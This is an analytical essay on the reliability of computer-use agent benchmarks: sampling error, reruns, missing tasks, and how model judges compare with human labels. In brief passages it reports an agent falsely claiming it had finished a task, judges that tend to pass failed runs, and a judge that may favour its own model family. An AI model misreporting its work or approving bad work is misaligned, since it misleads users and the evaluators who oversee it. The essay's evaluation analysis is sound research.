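*OSWORLD 2.0* contrasts its result with work by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR found that agents' success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the tasks take people. It summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the time people need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. According to the XLANG Lab, this pattern applies only partly to desktop work, where a short task can still require good timing or a careful look at an image.

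The overall results agree with METR's more than the contrast suggests, although the lab's explanation is convincing for particular tasks, such as the one with the drifting pop-up. The share of tasks that are hard for agents rises from 44.4% to 57.4% to 76.3% as tasks go from easy to hard for people, and completion also falls as tasks take people longer. The case for a different pattern on the desktop depends largely on the nine easy tasks.

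A time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, would be hard to calculate for these agents. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of the tasks in even the shortest group, so their time horizons are below 45 minutes, where the benchmark has few tasks.

### How much of a lead is chance

Completion rates are imprecise with only about a hundred tasks. Opus 4.8's 20.6% corresponds to 22 successes in 107 tasks, which has a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, which had 14 successes in 108 tasks, the interval is 8% to 21%. For Opus 5, it is 35% to 54% if the 44.33% score represents 43 successes in 97 tasks.

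These intervals treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger set of similar work. They estimate how well the agent would do on other tasks like these, if the benchmark's tasks are representative.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tasks that only one of them completed are more useful for comparing them than their totals. Opus 4.8 completed 22 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14. If all 14 are among the 22, then Opus 4.8 alone completed eight tasks and GPT-5.5 alone completed none. Between two equally good agents, a split as lopsided as 8 to 0 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the agents have only seven completed tasks in common, the split is 15 to 7, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance about 13% of the time. The XLANG Lab has released recordings of its agents' runs, so it could publish this comparison alongside the totals.

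### Running the same task again

An agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next, because models choose their words and actions partly at random and pages load at different speeds. Most published scores can't show how often this happens. In Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results, nearly every entry comes from a single run, so the 0.0 in the standard deviation column means that variation wasn't measured.

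The best-measured entry is Simular's Agent S3 with GPT-5, which made ten full runs. Its average was 62.6% and its standard deviation 1.5 points. This is enough for a rough estimate of its consistency. If the agent's chance of passing task *i* is pᵢ and the *n* tasks don't affect one another, then

(standard deviation of the score)² = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n²

With 361 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.015 across ten runs, p(1 − p) averages about 0.08, where p is the agent's chance of passing a given task. Two runs of the same task give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), so about 16% of verdicts would change from one run to the next. The agent would pass about 54% of the tasks on both runs, compared with 62.6% on one. Ten runs give only a loose estimate of the standard deviation, so the true share of changed verdicts could be half of 16% or more than double it.

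An agent's score from a single run doesn't show how consistent the agent is, and consistency makes a large difference to a user. An agent that scores 44% might complete the same tasks every time, so that its user soon learns which ones to give it, or it might have a 44% chance on every task, so that its user has to check everything.

The second agent would gain much more from repeated attempts. Ten tries would give it at least one success on over 99% of tasks, though something would still have to pick out the successful attempt. Simular ran Agent S3 ten times per task and selected one attempt, which raised its score with GPT-5 from 62.6% to 69.9%. A ten-attempt version that used both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 72.6%, compared with 66.0% for single attempts with Opus 4.5 alone. This method works well on a virtual machine that the harness can reset, but not for tasks with actions that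 can't be undone, such as emailing a client.

Laboratories also differ in which of their runs they report. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's 70.6% for Opus 5 is an average of five runs, while Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three. OpenAI reports the highest score at any reasoning setting. The best of three runs with the same model and setup is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With Agent S3's standard deviation, that would add 1.3 points, and scores on a benchmark of 108 tasks probably vary more than that. Google's and Anthropic's scores are 1.4 points apart, so their order is very weak evidence of which model is better.

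### Missing runs

Like Opus 5's 43 out of 97, two other results on the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard seem to leave out some tasks. Opus 5 scored 36.89% at a lower setting, which fits 38 out of 103, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, in second place, scored 39.25%, which fits 42 out of 107. Three other entries, at 28.98%, 27.34% and 22.32%, don't fit any count out of 108 or fewer tasks, so they may be averages of several runs.

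The leaderboard has no explanation for the missing tasks, but there is other evidence that some runs have no score. In an appendix, *OSWORLD 2.0* reports no score for Opus 4.7 on task 048 and gives the model's result as 15 out of 107, or 14.0%. The paper's main results list 13.9%, which is 15 out of 108. So the first figure excludes the missing run, and the second counts it as a failure. Stanford's AIMS lab has collected 1,835 task-by-task results for *OSWORLD 2.0*, out of a possible 2,268 for 108 tasks under 21 test conditions.

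Testers can fairly leave out a run that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a failure at the hosting company. But long, difficult runs have more time to crash, and the agent can cause a crash itself by filling up the disk or freezing the machine. Dropping all crashed runs therefore removes some of the agent's failures. Testers also differ in how they score interrupted runs. At a September talk by Mengqi Yuan, who co-led *OSWORLD 2.0*, the host cited a note from Anthropic that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had scored zero on certain tasks because safeguards intervened. Another tester might have excluded those runs from the score.

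For the older benchmark, Xie and colleagues explicitly accept results on either all 369 tasks or the 361 that don't need Google Drive. An agent that scores 86.0% on the 361 would score 84.1% on the full set if it failed the other eight, and 86.3% if it passed them.

Missing tasks could change Opus 5's score more. Its completion rate would be 43 out of 108 (39.8%) if all 11 missing tasks were failures, and 50.0% if all were successes. Muse Spark 1.3 has only one missing task, and counting it as a failure gives 42 out of 108 (38.9%). With all missing tasks counted as failures, Opus 5's lead would shrink from five percentage points to about one, a difference of one task.

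## Model judges that read screenshots, tested against people

Unlike a checker, which works for only one task, a model judge needs no new code for each new task. Developers use model judges to score agents and to pick out successful runs for training. A judge that often passes bad runs inflates the scores and lets those runs into the training data.

### What the judge gets to see

In the simplest setup, the judge receives the instruction and some screenshots and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. A 300-step run has more screenshots than a model can read carefully, so the designers have to choose which ones to send. They also decide whether the judge sees the agent's actions, written reasoning and closing message.

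The table compares five designs. WebVoyager is a 2024 web benchmark with its own judge. WebJudge comes from Online-Mind2Web (Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks on live websites. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, also for web tasks. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 models as judges under one standard setup. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that can also inspect the machine after the run.

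| Judge | Screenshots | Agent's text | Files and settings | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | All, or the last 30 of a longer run | Final answer only | No | One question |
| WebJudge | Those most relevant to the task | Actions, but not the final answer | No | One question, after listing key points |
| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each criterion | Actions and final answer | No | A scored checklist, then one question |
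| OSReward setup | The last five | Actions and reasoning | No | One question |
| VeriCUA | Any it asks for | Actions and reasoning, as claims to check | Yes, if the machine is still available | A checklist, with the option to abstain |

A checklist breaks the broad question into smaller ones. For the spreadsheet job, these might be whether the dates ascend, whether each order kept its own details, and whether Dana received the file. OSWorld-Pro has a model judge each subgoal. Rosset and colleagues credit good checklists with about half of their judge's improvement during development. Their model writes the list from the instruction alone, because a model that writes and scores the list in one step tends to tailor the criteria to whatever the agent did. The model may still invent requirements that the user never stated, which lowers a good agent's score.

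VeriCUA writes its checklist after inspecting the application and its files, or the recording if the machine is no longer available, because a checklist written without this step may assume a folder or menu that the program doesn't have. Only results that the instruction asks for can become mandatory requirements. This rule makes it harder to tailor the checklist to what the agent did, which Rosset and colleagues worry about, but probably doesn't prevent it when the judge has already read the agent's run.

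### What a screenshot can hide

A document can look the same on screen whether or not the agent has saved it. A spreadsheet with 400 rows may show only the first 40, and a cell that displays $1,250 may contain a typed number where the user wanted a formula. The judge would also need to see the original file to detect that the agent had scrambled a sheet.

In one case from *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), an agent correctly used GIMP to compress an image to under 600 KB, but the judge couldn't confirm this because no screenshot showed the file size.

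Researchers attributed only one of 53 errors by the judge GLM-4.5V to missing information. In 16 cases the judge misread the screen, for example by not noticing that a strikethrough missed the last few characters of a line. In 19 it read the screen correctly but reasoned badly, and in nine it misunderstood an action. In the other eight it didn't know the software well enough. For instance, when a user asked for larger text, the agent magnified the whole screen, and the judge passed the run because it didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for text size and screen magnification.

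Hidden faults are probably more common than one in 53 suggests, because the people who label recordings mostly see the same screenshots as the judge. If a saved file is wrong but nothing on screen shows it, both will pass the run, and this will count as agreement. In OSReward, three annotators reviewed every screenshot, thought and action of each run, but this could still miss faults that are visible only when the files are opened. The experts who labelled *AgentRewardBench*, the collection of web recordings, could consult the web environment when the screenshots weren't enough.

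### Narrow questions about a result

Model judges agree with people most closely when given the least to decide. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the judge answers only yes-or-no questions and never evaluates a whole run. To test this, the XLANG Lab prepared three states for each of 20 tasks, using intermediate states from agents' runs and creating others by hand where necessary. It then compared four judges' answers with those of human annotators.

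Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on 98.5% of the items, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 on 93.0% with medium reasoning and 94.9% on its highest setting. Weighting the items by their share of the score gives a similar range, from 93.6% to 98.6%. The judges were generally more reliable on text than on images. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on its highest setting were sometimes stricter than the people, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a closer match.

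These rates apply to single items. Suppose a task has five items and the judge's errors are independent. At 98.5% per item, the judge gets all five right 93% of the time, but at 93.0% it does so only 70% of the time. The figures also come from judge prompts that the lab had already screened for accuracy. An overall agreement rate doesn't separate wrong passes from wrong failures. If people marked 90% of the items as failed, a judge that always answered no would agree with them 90% of the time.

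### Verdicts on whole runs

Whole runs are much harder to judge. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues compared 12 judges with experts' verdicts on web tasks. Their main measure was *precision*, the share of a judge's passes that are real successes, and no judge reached 70%. GPT-4o, reading a text description of the final page, came closest at 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the successful runs. In one error, a judge passed a run in which the agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box but only put the right cereal in the cart. The judge's output wrongly described the cereal as purchased.

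On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge overestimated all four agents' success rates, by 10 percentage points on average, while the benchmark's own checkers underestimated them by 12. Both the judge and the checkers wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent. Replacing the checkers with this judge would have made the scores too high instead of too low, but not much more accurate.

Rosset and colleagues report that WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of Online-Mind2Web verdicts, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. When they tested both judges on 106 new runs from the same benchmark by the web agent Fara-7B, agreement fell to 64% for WebJudge and 48% for WebVoyager's judge. The new test involved a different agent, different labellers and probably a different standard for success. A judge that does well in one validation study may therefore do badly on another agent's attempts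 at the same tasks.

The Universal Verifier agreed with people on 88% of the same 106 runs. A good deal of its advantage over the two older judges seems to come from the model behind it, GPT-5.2. When Rosset and colleagues put GPT-5.2 into the older judges, agreement rose to 74% for both, closing well over half of the gap for WebVoyager's judge and about two-fifths for WebJudge. They nevertheless attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design rather than the model.

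All of these are web tasks, where the result is often an answer or a page that the judge can read. *CUARewardBench* tests judges on the desktop, with 272 runs by seven agents on OSWorld tasks. All the runs are shorter than 25 steps, and the team left out tasks that no agent completed or that nearly all did. GLM-4.5V was the best of the seven open-weight models tested as judges, with an accuracy of 80% to 82% depending on the prompt. With the more lenient prompt, it passed 92.8% of the successful runs, with a precision of 76.8%. A stricter prompt, which also asked for redundant steps and the first error, raised precision to 82.9%, but the judge then passed only 77.0% of the successful runs.

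Judging individual actions was even harder. The team chose 346 actions that had clearly helped or harmed a run, favouring helpful ones that weren't obvious and harmful ones that looked reasonable. The best single judge classified 67.9% of them correctly, compared with the 52.6% it would have scored by calling every action helpful.

OSReward tests newer judges on longer runs. Its 1,019 runs, of up to 100 steps, come from the web, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. When the three annotators disagreed about a run, two senior reviewers settled the verdict together. In total, 440 runs counted as successes. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%. It correctly judged 91.1% of the successes and 88.9% of the failures. GPT-4o, the leading judge in *AgentRewardBench*, correctly judged 96.8% of the successes but only 69.0% of the failures.

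The 284 hardest runs in OSReward are mostly ones the annotators disagreed on. Opus 4.8's accuracy drops to 69.7% on these runs. About 70% of the runs are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would do about as well. This result is weak evidence of performance on ordinary runs, but it shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on which runs are tested. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for desktop agents, reports that its judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs, with most of the disagreements on borderline cases. Agreement would have been lower on a set with more borderline cases.

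### Taking evidence away

Dong and colleagues tested how much the screenshots matter in their audit of recorded failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet labelled the runs with screenshots, and again with only the agent's reasoning and actions. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. The number of runs in which the model found that the checker had rejected good work fell from 14 to eight for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to six for Claude. Agreement between the two models also fell, from κ = 0.71 to κ = 0.60.

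Twelve or thirteen changes in 150 runs is 8% or 9%, which could be mostly noise. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that rerunning a judge on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, changes 6% to 9% of its verdicts. The direction of the changes is better evidence of a real effect, because both models became less likely to overrule the checker. But these are runs that the models labelled as wrongly failed, and some of the labels may be mistaken. The test is therefore better evidence that screenshots affect verdicts than that they improve them. It covers only recorded failures, so it provides no evidence about bad runs that a checker had passed.

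Giving a judge more than one or two screenshots changes its accuracy little on average. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues varied the number from one to 16, each judge's accuracy moved by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Lù and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o mini, whose precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot and still 60.7% with no view of the final page. An agent's own account of its work can therefore sway even a judge that has the screenshots.

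Sun, Cheng and colleagues added screenshots only from the end of the run, so their results don't show that a judge can do without earlier ones. If the decisive mistake came at step 40 of 100, neither the last five screenshots nor the last 16 would include it. The Universal Verifier searches the whole run for the screens relevant to each requirement, which seems better suited to long tasks. The longest runs in OSReward have 100 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 in *OSWORLD 2.0*, so judges may well be less accurate on *OSWORLD 2.0* than these studies suggest.

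### The tendency to approve

Most judges are more likely to pass a failed run than to fail a successful one. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this *agreement bias*. They had 14 model configurations judge about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena and OSWorld, using the benchmarks' checkers as the reference. The judges passed 80% to 96% of the recorded successes, but caught only 34% to 78% of the recorded failures. GPT-5 caught the most failures and Gemini 2.5 Lite the fewest.

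Faulty checkers could also make a judge look lenient, because the judge may correctly pass work that a checker wrongly rejects. Andrade and colleagues corrected the clear faults in VisualWebArena's checkers before the test, but they relied on the official checkers for OSWorld. The OSWorld runs came from UI-TARS-1.5, and an audit by Cui and colleagues implies that 8% to 11% of that agent's recorded failures were really successes. The judge that Andrade and colleagues studied most closely passed 27% to 40% of the agent's recorded failures, depending on the prompt and settings. Checker errors can therefore explain some of the apparent leniency, but probably not most of it.

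The usual ways of improving a model's answers helped only a little. On VisualWebArena, this judge caught 44% of the failures without step-by-step reasoning and 47% with it. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised this to 48%, and a model's built-in thinking mode raised it to 55%. These judges could normally answer "partial success", which counted as a failure. When that option was removed, leaving only success and failure, the share of failures caught fell from 47% to 36%. Without the middle option, a judge may label a run a success even when it has detected a flaw.

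Andrade and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from how developers train the models, including training on human approval. Persuasive reports from the agents can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in this study didn't read any text the agents had written.

In their two-step remedy, the judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what good work would involve. It then judges the run using this description. On OSWorld, the share of failures caught rose from 63% to 81%, while the share of successes passed fell from 97% to 92%. On VisualWebArena, the share of failures caught rose from 47% to 71%, and the share of successes passed fell from 90% to 84%. Stronger judges gained less. GPT-5 caught 87% of failures, up from 78%, and passed almost the same share of successes as before.

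Some of the successes that the two-step judge rejects were lucky. In one kind of run, the agent is asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain type and buys the first search result. The checker passes the run if the product is the right one, but the judge rejects it because the agent never compared prices. Like the judge, OSReward's annotators fail a correct answer if the agent didn't obtain or verify it through the computer. A judge can therefore look too strict against one set of labels and about right against another.

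The tendency to approve has weakened in newer models but hasn't disappeared. Wrong passes outnumber wrong failures by about three to one across all the judges in OSReward, and by about two to one among the strongest. A few judges are more likely to reject a success than to pass a failure. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, passes 80.9% of successes and rejects 87.2% of failures. The Universal Verifier also rejects successes more often, passing only 1% of the failures but rejecting 32% of the successes in the 140 runs that Rosset and colleagues used for development.

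Adding more judges helps only a little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In OSReward, a majority vote of the best three judges is only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the pool is right on 99% of the runs, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

*CUARewardBench* gets more accurate verdicts from a group of judges by accepting a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt all agree. The precision of the group's pass verdicts rises to 89.8%, and 93.3% of its failure verdicts are right. The published rates imply that the group gives no verdict on about 35% of the runs. This is reasonable for a developer who is collecting training data and can discard the doubtful runs. An evaluator who has to report a success rate can't discard them, because they are probably harder than the rest.

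### Letting the judge open the files

VeriCUA checks for hidden faults by reading files, databases and settings as well as the screen. It treats the agent's closing message as a claim to check, never as proof. Sun, Yu and colleagues used runs from the phone benchmark AndroidWorld to compare a version that could only look at the screen with one that could also read stored data. The second version reached a verdict more often without passing more failed runs. Every extra correct verdict relied on a file or an app's stored data.

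On OSWorld, VeriCUA passed 13.9% of the recorded failures, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary screenshot judge using the same model. Some of this improvement comes from VeriCUA giving no verdict on 22% of the runs, which the study scores as failures and which therefore can't add false passes. VeriCUA agreed with the checker on 88.7% of the runs it decided, while the screenshot judge, which had to decide every run, agreed on 73.4%.

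VeriCUA's 13.9% false positive rate is measured against the verdicts of OSWorld's own checkers. On the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Cui and colleagues audited, even a perfect judge would have had a false positive rate of 21% by this measure, because the checkers failed some runs that had succeeded. Cui and colleagues give the same explanation for the apparently low precision of their own AI verifier. That 21% figure may be different for the Gemini agent that VeriCUA judged, but some of VeriCUA's "false" passes are probably correct. Identifying them would require human labels.

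### When most runs fail

How much a judge's pass can be trusted also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent completes 20.6% of its tasks, the best result in the original *OSWORLD 2.0* paper, and a model that judges whole runs is right on 90% of successes and 90% of failures. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge would pass about 185 of the 206 successes and about 79 of the 794 failures, so only about 70% of its passes would be real successes.

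In general, if *q* is the agent's true success rate, *s* the share of successes that the judge passes and *f* the share of failures that it catches, then

share of passes that are real = qs / (qs + (1 − q)(1 − f))

With Claude Opus 4.8's rates from OSReward (*s* = 0.911 and *f* = 0.889), 68% of passes would be correct. For an agent that completes 83.5% of its tasks, 98% of the passes given by the judge that is right 90% of the time would be correct.

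The same judge would give the weaker agent a score of 26.5% instead of 20.6%, and the stronger one 76.8% instead of 83.5%. The recorded score is qs + (1 − q)(1 − f), so an evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can solve for *q* to recover the true rate. But this correction doesn't identify which runs were wrongly passed. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent, and WebJudge's drop from 85.7% agreement to 64% is a reason to doubt that.

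On the 106 Online-Mind2Web runs, the Universal Verifier passed only 8% of the failures. But the published rates imply that only about 18 of those runs succeeded, so roughly seven of its 19 or so passes were wrong. On the 140 development runs, more than half of which succeeded, nearly all of its passes were right.

Having people check a random sample of the runs a judge passes shows how reliable those passes are. *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for agents that combine the screen with the command line, did this for the judge that filters its training data. Three annotators rescored 480 accepted runs and 480 rejected ones from 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Of the accepted runs, 475 were complete successes and five were partial successes. Of the rejected runs, 25 were complete successes. When the two groups are weighted by how often the judge accepts a run in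 practice, it agreed with the annotators 97.0% of the time. Few other judges do this well on whole runs, and a different agent or harder tasks would require a new sample.

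## Human labels on each step and subgoal

People can judge single steps to find where an agent went wrong, which a verdict on the whole run doesn't show. Some researchers ask a model what it would do at each point in a recorded task and compare its answer with actions that people have approved. Others let an agent do the task on a live computer and then have people label what it did.

### Matching actions to a recording

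*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentNetBench, a set of 100 recordings of people doing tasks on Windows and macOS. The recordings come from AgentNet, a much larger collection used as training data. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the earlier steps and the screenshot from the recording, and proposes an action. A program compares this action with the ones people approved for that step.

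The rule for a match depends on the type of action. A click must land inside a box around the target. Typed text is compared by edit distance, the number of characters that would have to change. A keyboard shortcut must match exactly. The model must also declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

A step often has several correct actions. To save a document, for example, a person can press Ctrl+S, click an icon or open the File menu. Many older step-level tests accept only the recorded action. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) found that this makes step scores a weak guide to live success during training. For AgentNetBench, people added other valid actions by hand. They probably added few, because the paper counts 2,143 actions in total. If that total includes the alternatives, each step has 1.2 to 1.7 approved actions on average, depending on which of the paper's step counts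 is right.

Tests like this are fast and repeatable, and they need no virtual machine. *OpenCUA* reports that models with higher step scores also complete more live tasks, at least when limited to 15 steps. But a small difference in step scores can correspond to a large difference in live task completion. OpenAI's computer-use model of the time matched an approved action on 73.1% of steps and completed 26.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks when limited to 15 steps. Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched an approved action on 67.0% of steps but completed only 4.4% of the tasks under the same limit.

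### Why a recording can't test recovery

Suppose the recorded task is to sort the orders for Dana, and the model proposes sorting only the date column. It loses the point for that step, but the next screenshot comes from the recording, in which a person sorted the whole table correctly. The model never receives a screenshot of the scrambled rows its action would have produced, so it has no error to detect or undo.

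Scoring each step against a recording can make a model look better than it is, because its mistakes never affect later steps. It can also make a model look worse, because a harmless wrong click counts as much as a disastrous one. The best model on AgentNetBench matched 79.1% of steps, and at that rate it would match every step of an average recording less than 2% of the time. Yet the same model completed 29.7% of the live OSWorld-Verified tasks within 15 steps. This is partly because those tasks are shorter, but some of its mismatched actions were also probably valid, and in live tasks it could correct some of its real mistakes.

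*UItron* (2025) reports a similar difference for agents on popular Chinese phone apps. The same models did consistently better on live apps than on recordings, where one failed step means a failed task. The paper attributes the difference to a live agent's ability to explore and recover.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested recovery directly by having agents take over runs that had already gone wrong. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents and found the first uncorrected mistake in each. They then restored the computer to its state at that point, or up to 25 steps later. The new agent received the history so far, with no warning that it contained an error.

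Agents noticed the inherited error in at most 44.0% of cases. The best completion rate was 25.5%, even though one success in three attempts was enough. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of ordinary tasks from a clean start, also with three attempts, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. These rates probably understate how well agents recover in general, because the sample includes only mistakes that the original agent failed to fix.

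Single steps are also hard to label because an error may not be evident until much later. Of the errors Hu and colleagues annotated, 78.1% became evident only three or more steps later, and the median delay was 17 steps. In one run, the user wanted his usual order from the salad chain Sweetgreen. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 and continued without it, but the problem became evident only at step 43, when the model falsely reported that it had finished. Someone labelling steps 4 to 42 one at a time might find most of them reasonable.

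### Four labels for every step

In OSWorld-Pro, released in September 2026, people label complete runs. Its 305 tasks include 117 that use less common programs, 109 that need at least four programs and 79 that run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. A language model wrote the tasks and another divided them into 2,814 subgoals. People checked and corrected the subgoals, and kept only tasks whose goals they rated 5 out of 5 for clarity and safety.

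The annotation guidelines give a small example. The agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. Each of these is a subgoal. When the agent clicks the New Slide button, the annotator records four things:

- which subgoal the step targets (here, adding the slide)
- whether that subgoal is feasible on this computer
- whether the step made visible progress towards it
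- whether the step completed it for the first time

The benchmark has 67,264 labels, four for each of 16,816 steps. Recordings average 55.1 steps, so the labels cover about 305 recordings, or one per task.

The labels follow detailed rules. If a required file is missing, the subgoal that needs it is labeled infeasible, even if the agent creates a substitute. Checking finished work normally counts as no progress, unless the check reveals a problem that changes what the agent does next. An agent that reopens Dana's spreadsheet and finds the rows intact gets no credit for that step, though many users would want it to check.

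The 25 annotators and reviewers came from five countries. Annotators needed a bachelor's degree and at least six months' experience labelling computer-use agents, and had to pass tests on Linux and on two sample tasks. People with coding skills handled tasks that involved code. Nobody was allowed to use a language model.

For each task, a reviewer labelled the whole run without seeing the annotator's work. Software then highlighted the differences between their labels. If the reviewer and annotator disagreed on more than 5% of steps, the annotator had to revise the labels. Wang and colleagues adopted this procedure because reviewers who started from someone else's labels could point out particular faults precisely but struggled to give comprehensive feedback.

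### Where the judge differs from people

Few evaluators could afford to have people label every new agent's runs this way, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could do the labeling. Their best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol on its highest reasoning setting, reads all of a run's screenshots, actions and written reasoning in a single request. The table shows how well people agreed with one another and how well this judge agreed with them.

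| Label | Agreement between people (κ) | People's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Agreement between people is far higher than the 0.45 that Rosset and colleagues found when people judged the process of a whole web run. Narrow questions and strict rules probably explain much of the difference. For example, a step can target only the subgoal the agent was already working on or the next one in the list, so people have little room to disagree.

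The last two columns report *macro-F1*, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight even if one is rare. This matters for feasibility because people marked 84.7% of steps feasible. A judge that always answered "feasible" would be right 84.7% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 46. The actual judge scored 61.9, which is better but still far below the human score of 91.6.

The judge marked 5.1% of steps infeasible, while people marked 15.3%, so it could have found at most a third of the steps that people marked infeasible. Based on its macro-F1, it probably found about a fifth. The same model did better with reasoning turned off, marking 9.7% of steps infeasible and scoring 67.5.

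Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is partly subjective. For example, a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. Their figures point to another difficulty, that feasibility can change during a run. Subgoals that were infeasible throughout account for only about 6% of steps, so more than half of the steps marked infeasible seem to belong to subgoals that were feasible at some other point, for instance after the agent removed an obstacle.

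The judge is much better at deciding whether a subgoal was eventually completed. It was right for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for an independent person. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed in a task was off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for people. These results support using the judge to count completed subgoals. They don't directly measure how often it correctly decides whether an agent completed every feasible subgoal in a task, which is the benchmark's main result and can change with a single wrong label.

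### Most subgoals, but not most tasks

Wang and colleagues then used the judge to score 14 models, with one run per task and a limit of 250 steps. A task counts as complete if the agent completes every feasible subgoal. The table shows six of the models. Each of the last three columns gives the average number of steps the agent spent per subgoal of one kind.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps: completed | Steps: feasible but failed | Steps: infeasible |
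|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 5.6 | 10.7 | 26.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are only about three tasks apart out of 305, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Sol is clearly ahead on feasible subgoals, completing 93.1% of them compared with 85.6% for Opus 5.

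If subgoals failed independently, with an average of 9.2 per task, the task completion rates would be

GPT-5.6-Sol: 0.931^9.2 ≈ 52%

Claude Opus 5: 0.856^9.2 ≈ 24%

Both agents did far better than this, so their failures must be concentrated in a minority of tasks. If tasks are about equally long, Sol missed an average of 2.5 subgoals in each task it didn't complete, and Opus 5 missed about 5.5.

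Failures should cluster when each subgoal depends on the one before. For example, an agent that can't create a workbook can't add a chart to it. Suppose an agent completes each of nine subgoals with probability *p* and completes none after its first failure. To complete 75.7% of tasks, it needs a *p* of about 0.97, and it will then complete about 86% of subgoals, almost exactly as Opus 5 did. The same calculation predicts 85% for Sol, but Sol completed 93.1%. Sol may tend to fail near the end of a task, or it may skip a subgoal and still complete later ones that didn't depend on it.

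These estimates are rough. Tasks have between 2 and 27 subgoals, and accounting for that range raises the two predictions that assume independence to roughly 55% and 30%. Some tasks are also harder than others from start to finish, so failures would cluster in those tasks even if the outcome of one subgoal didn't affect the others.

The benchmark relies on human labels to decide which subgoals are feasible, but annotators judge feasibility only when an agent attempts a subgoal. In the labelled recordings, the agents never attempted 23.1% of the subgoals, so the labels can't show whether another agent could have completed those subgoals.

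The judge may also favour models from its own family. On completed tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol, as judge, ranked four other models above itself, which Wang and colleagues find reassuring. On completed subgoals, however, the three GPT-5.6 models take the top three places. They may have earned those places, but we can't tell from either ranking whether the judge is biased without knowing how the models should have ranked. Human labels on a sample of the new runs would be better evidence.

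The results for weaker agents are clearer. MiniMax M3 scores 75.2% on OSWorld, only about eight points below Opus 5's 83.4%. On OSWorld-Pro, it completes 28.9% of tasks compared with 75.7% for Opus 5, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by judge error or chance.

### Steps that lead nowhere

The final state of a computer doesn't show how much effort an agent wasted. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 steps that had nothing to do with its goal. In the recordings that people labelled, about a third of the steps went to subgoals the agent never completed.

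Ideally, an agent would give up quickly on an infeasible subgoal and keep trying on a feasible one. Opus 5 stops after about ten steps in both cases, so it may give up early on infeasible subgoals more because it moves on quickly in general than because it recognises that they are impossible. Sonnet 5 is more persistent with both, and spends an average of 39.8 steps on an infeasible subgoal, which wastes the user's time and money. These averages may depend on a few very long attempts, since people found only about 56 infeasible subgoals that the agent attempted in the labelled runs.

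The labels can also show which kinds of action a model struggles with. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's steps with a click made progress, compared with 89.0% for Opus 5. MiniMax M3's recordings include simple failures such as missing the button that closes a window. For steps that drag or move the pointer, the share that made progress rose from 41.0% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 74.3% with Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can use results like these to decide what to train next.

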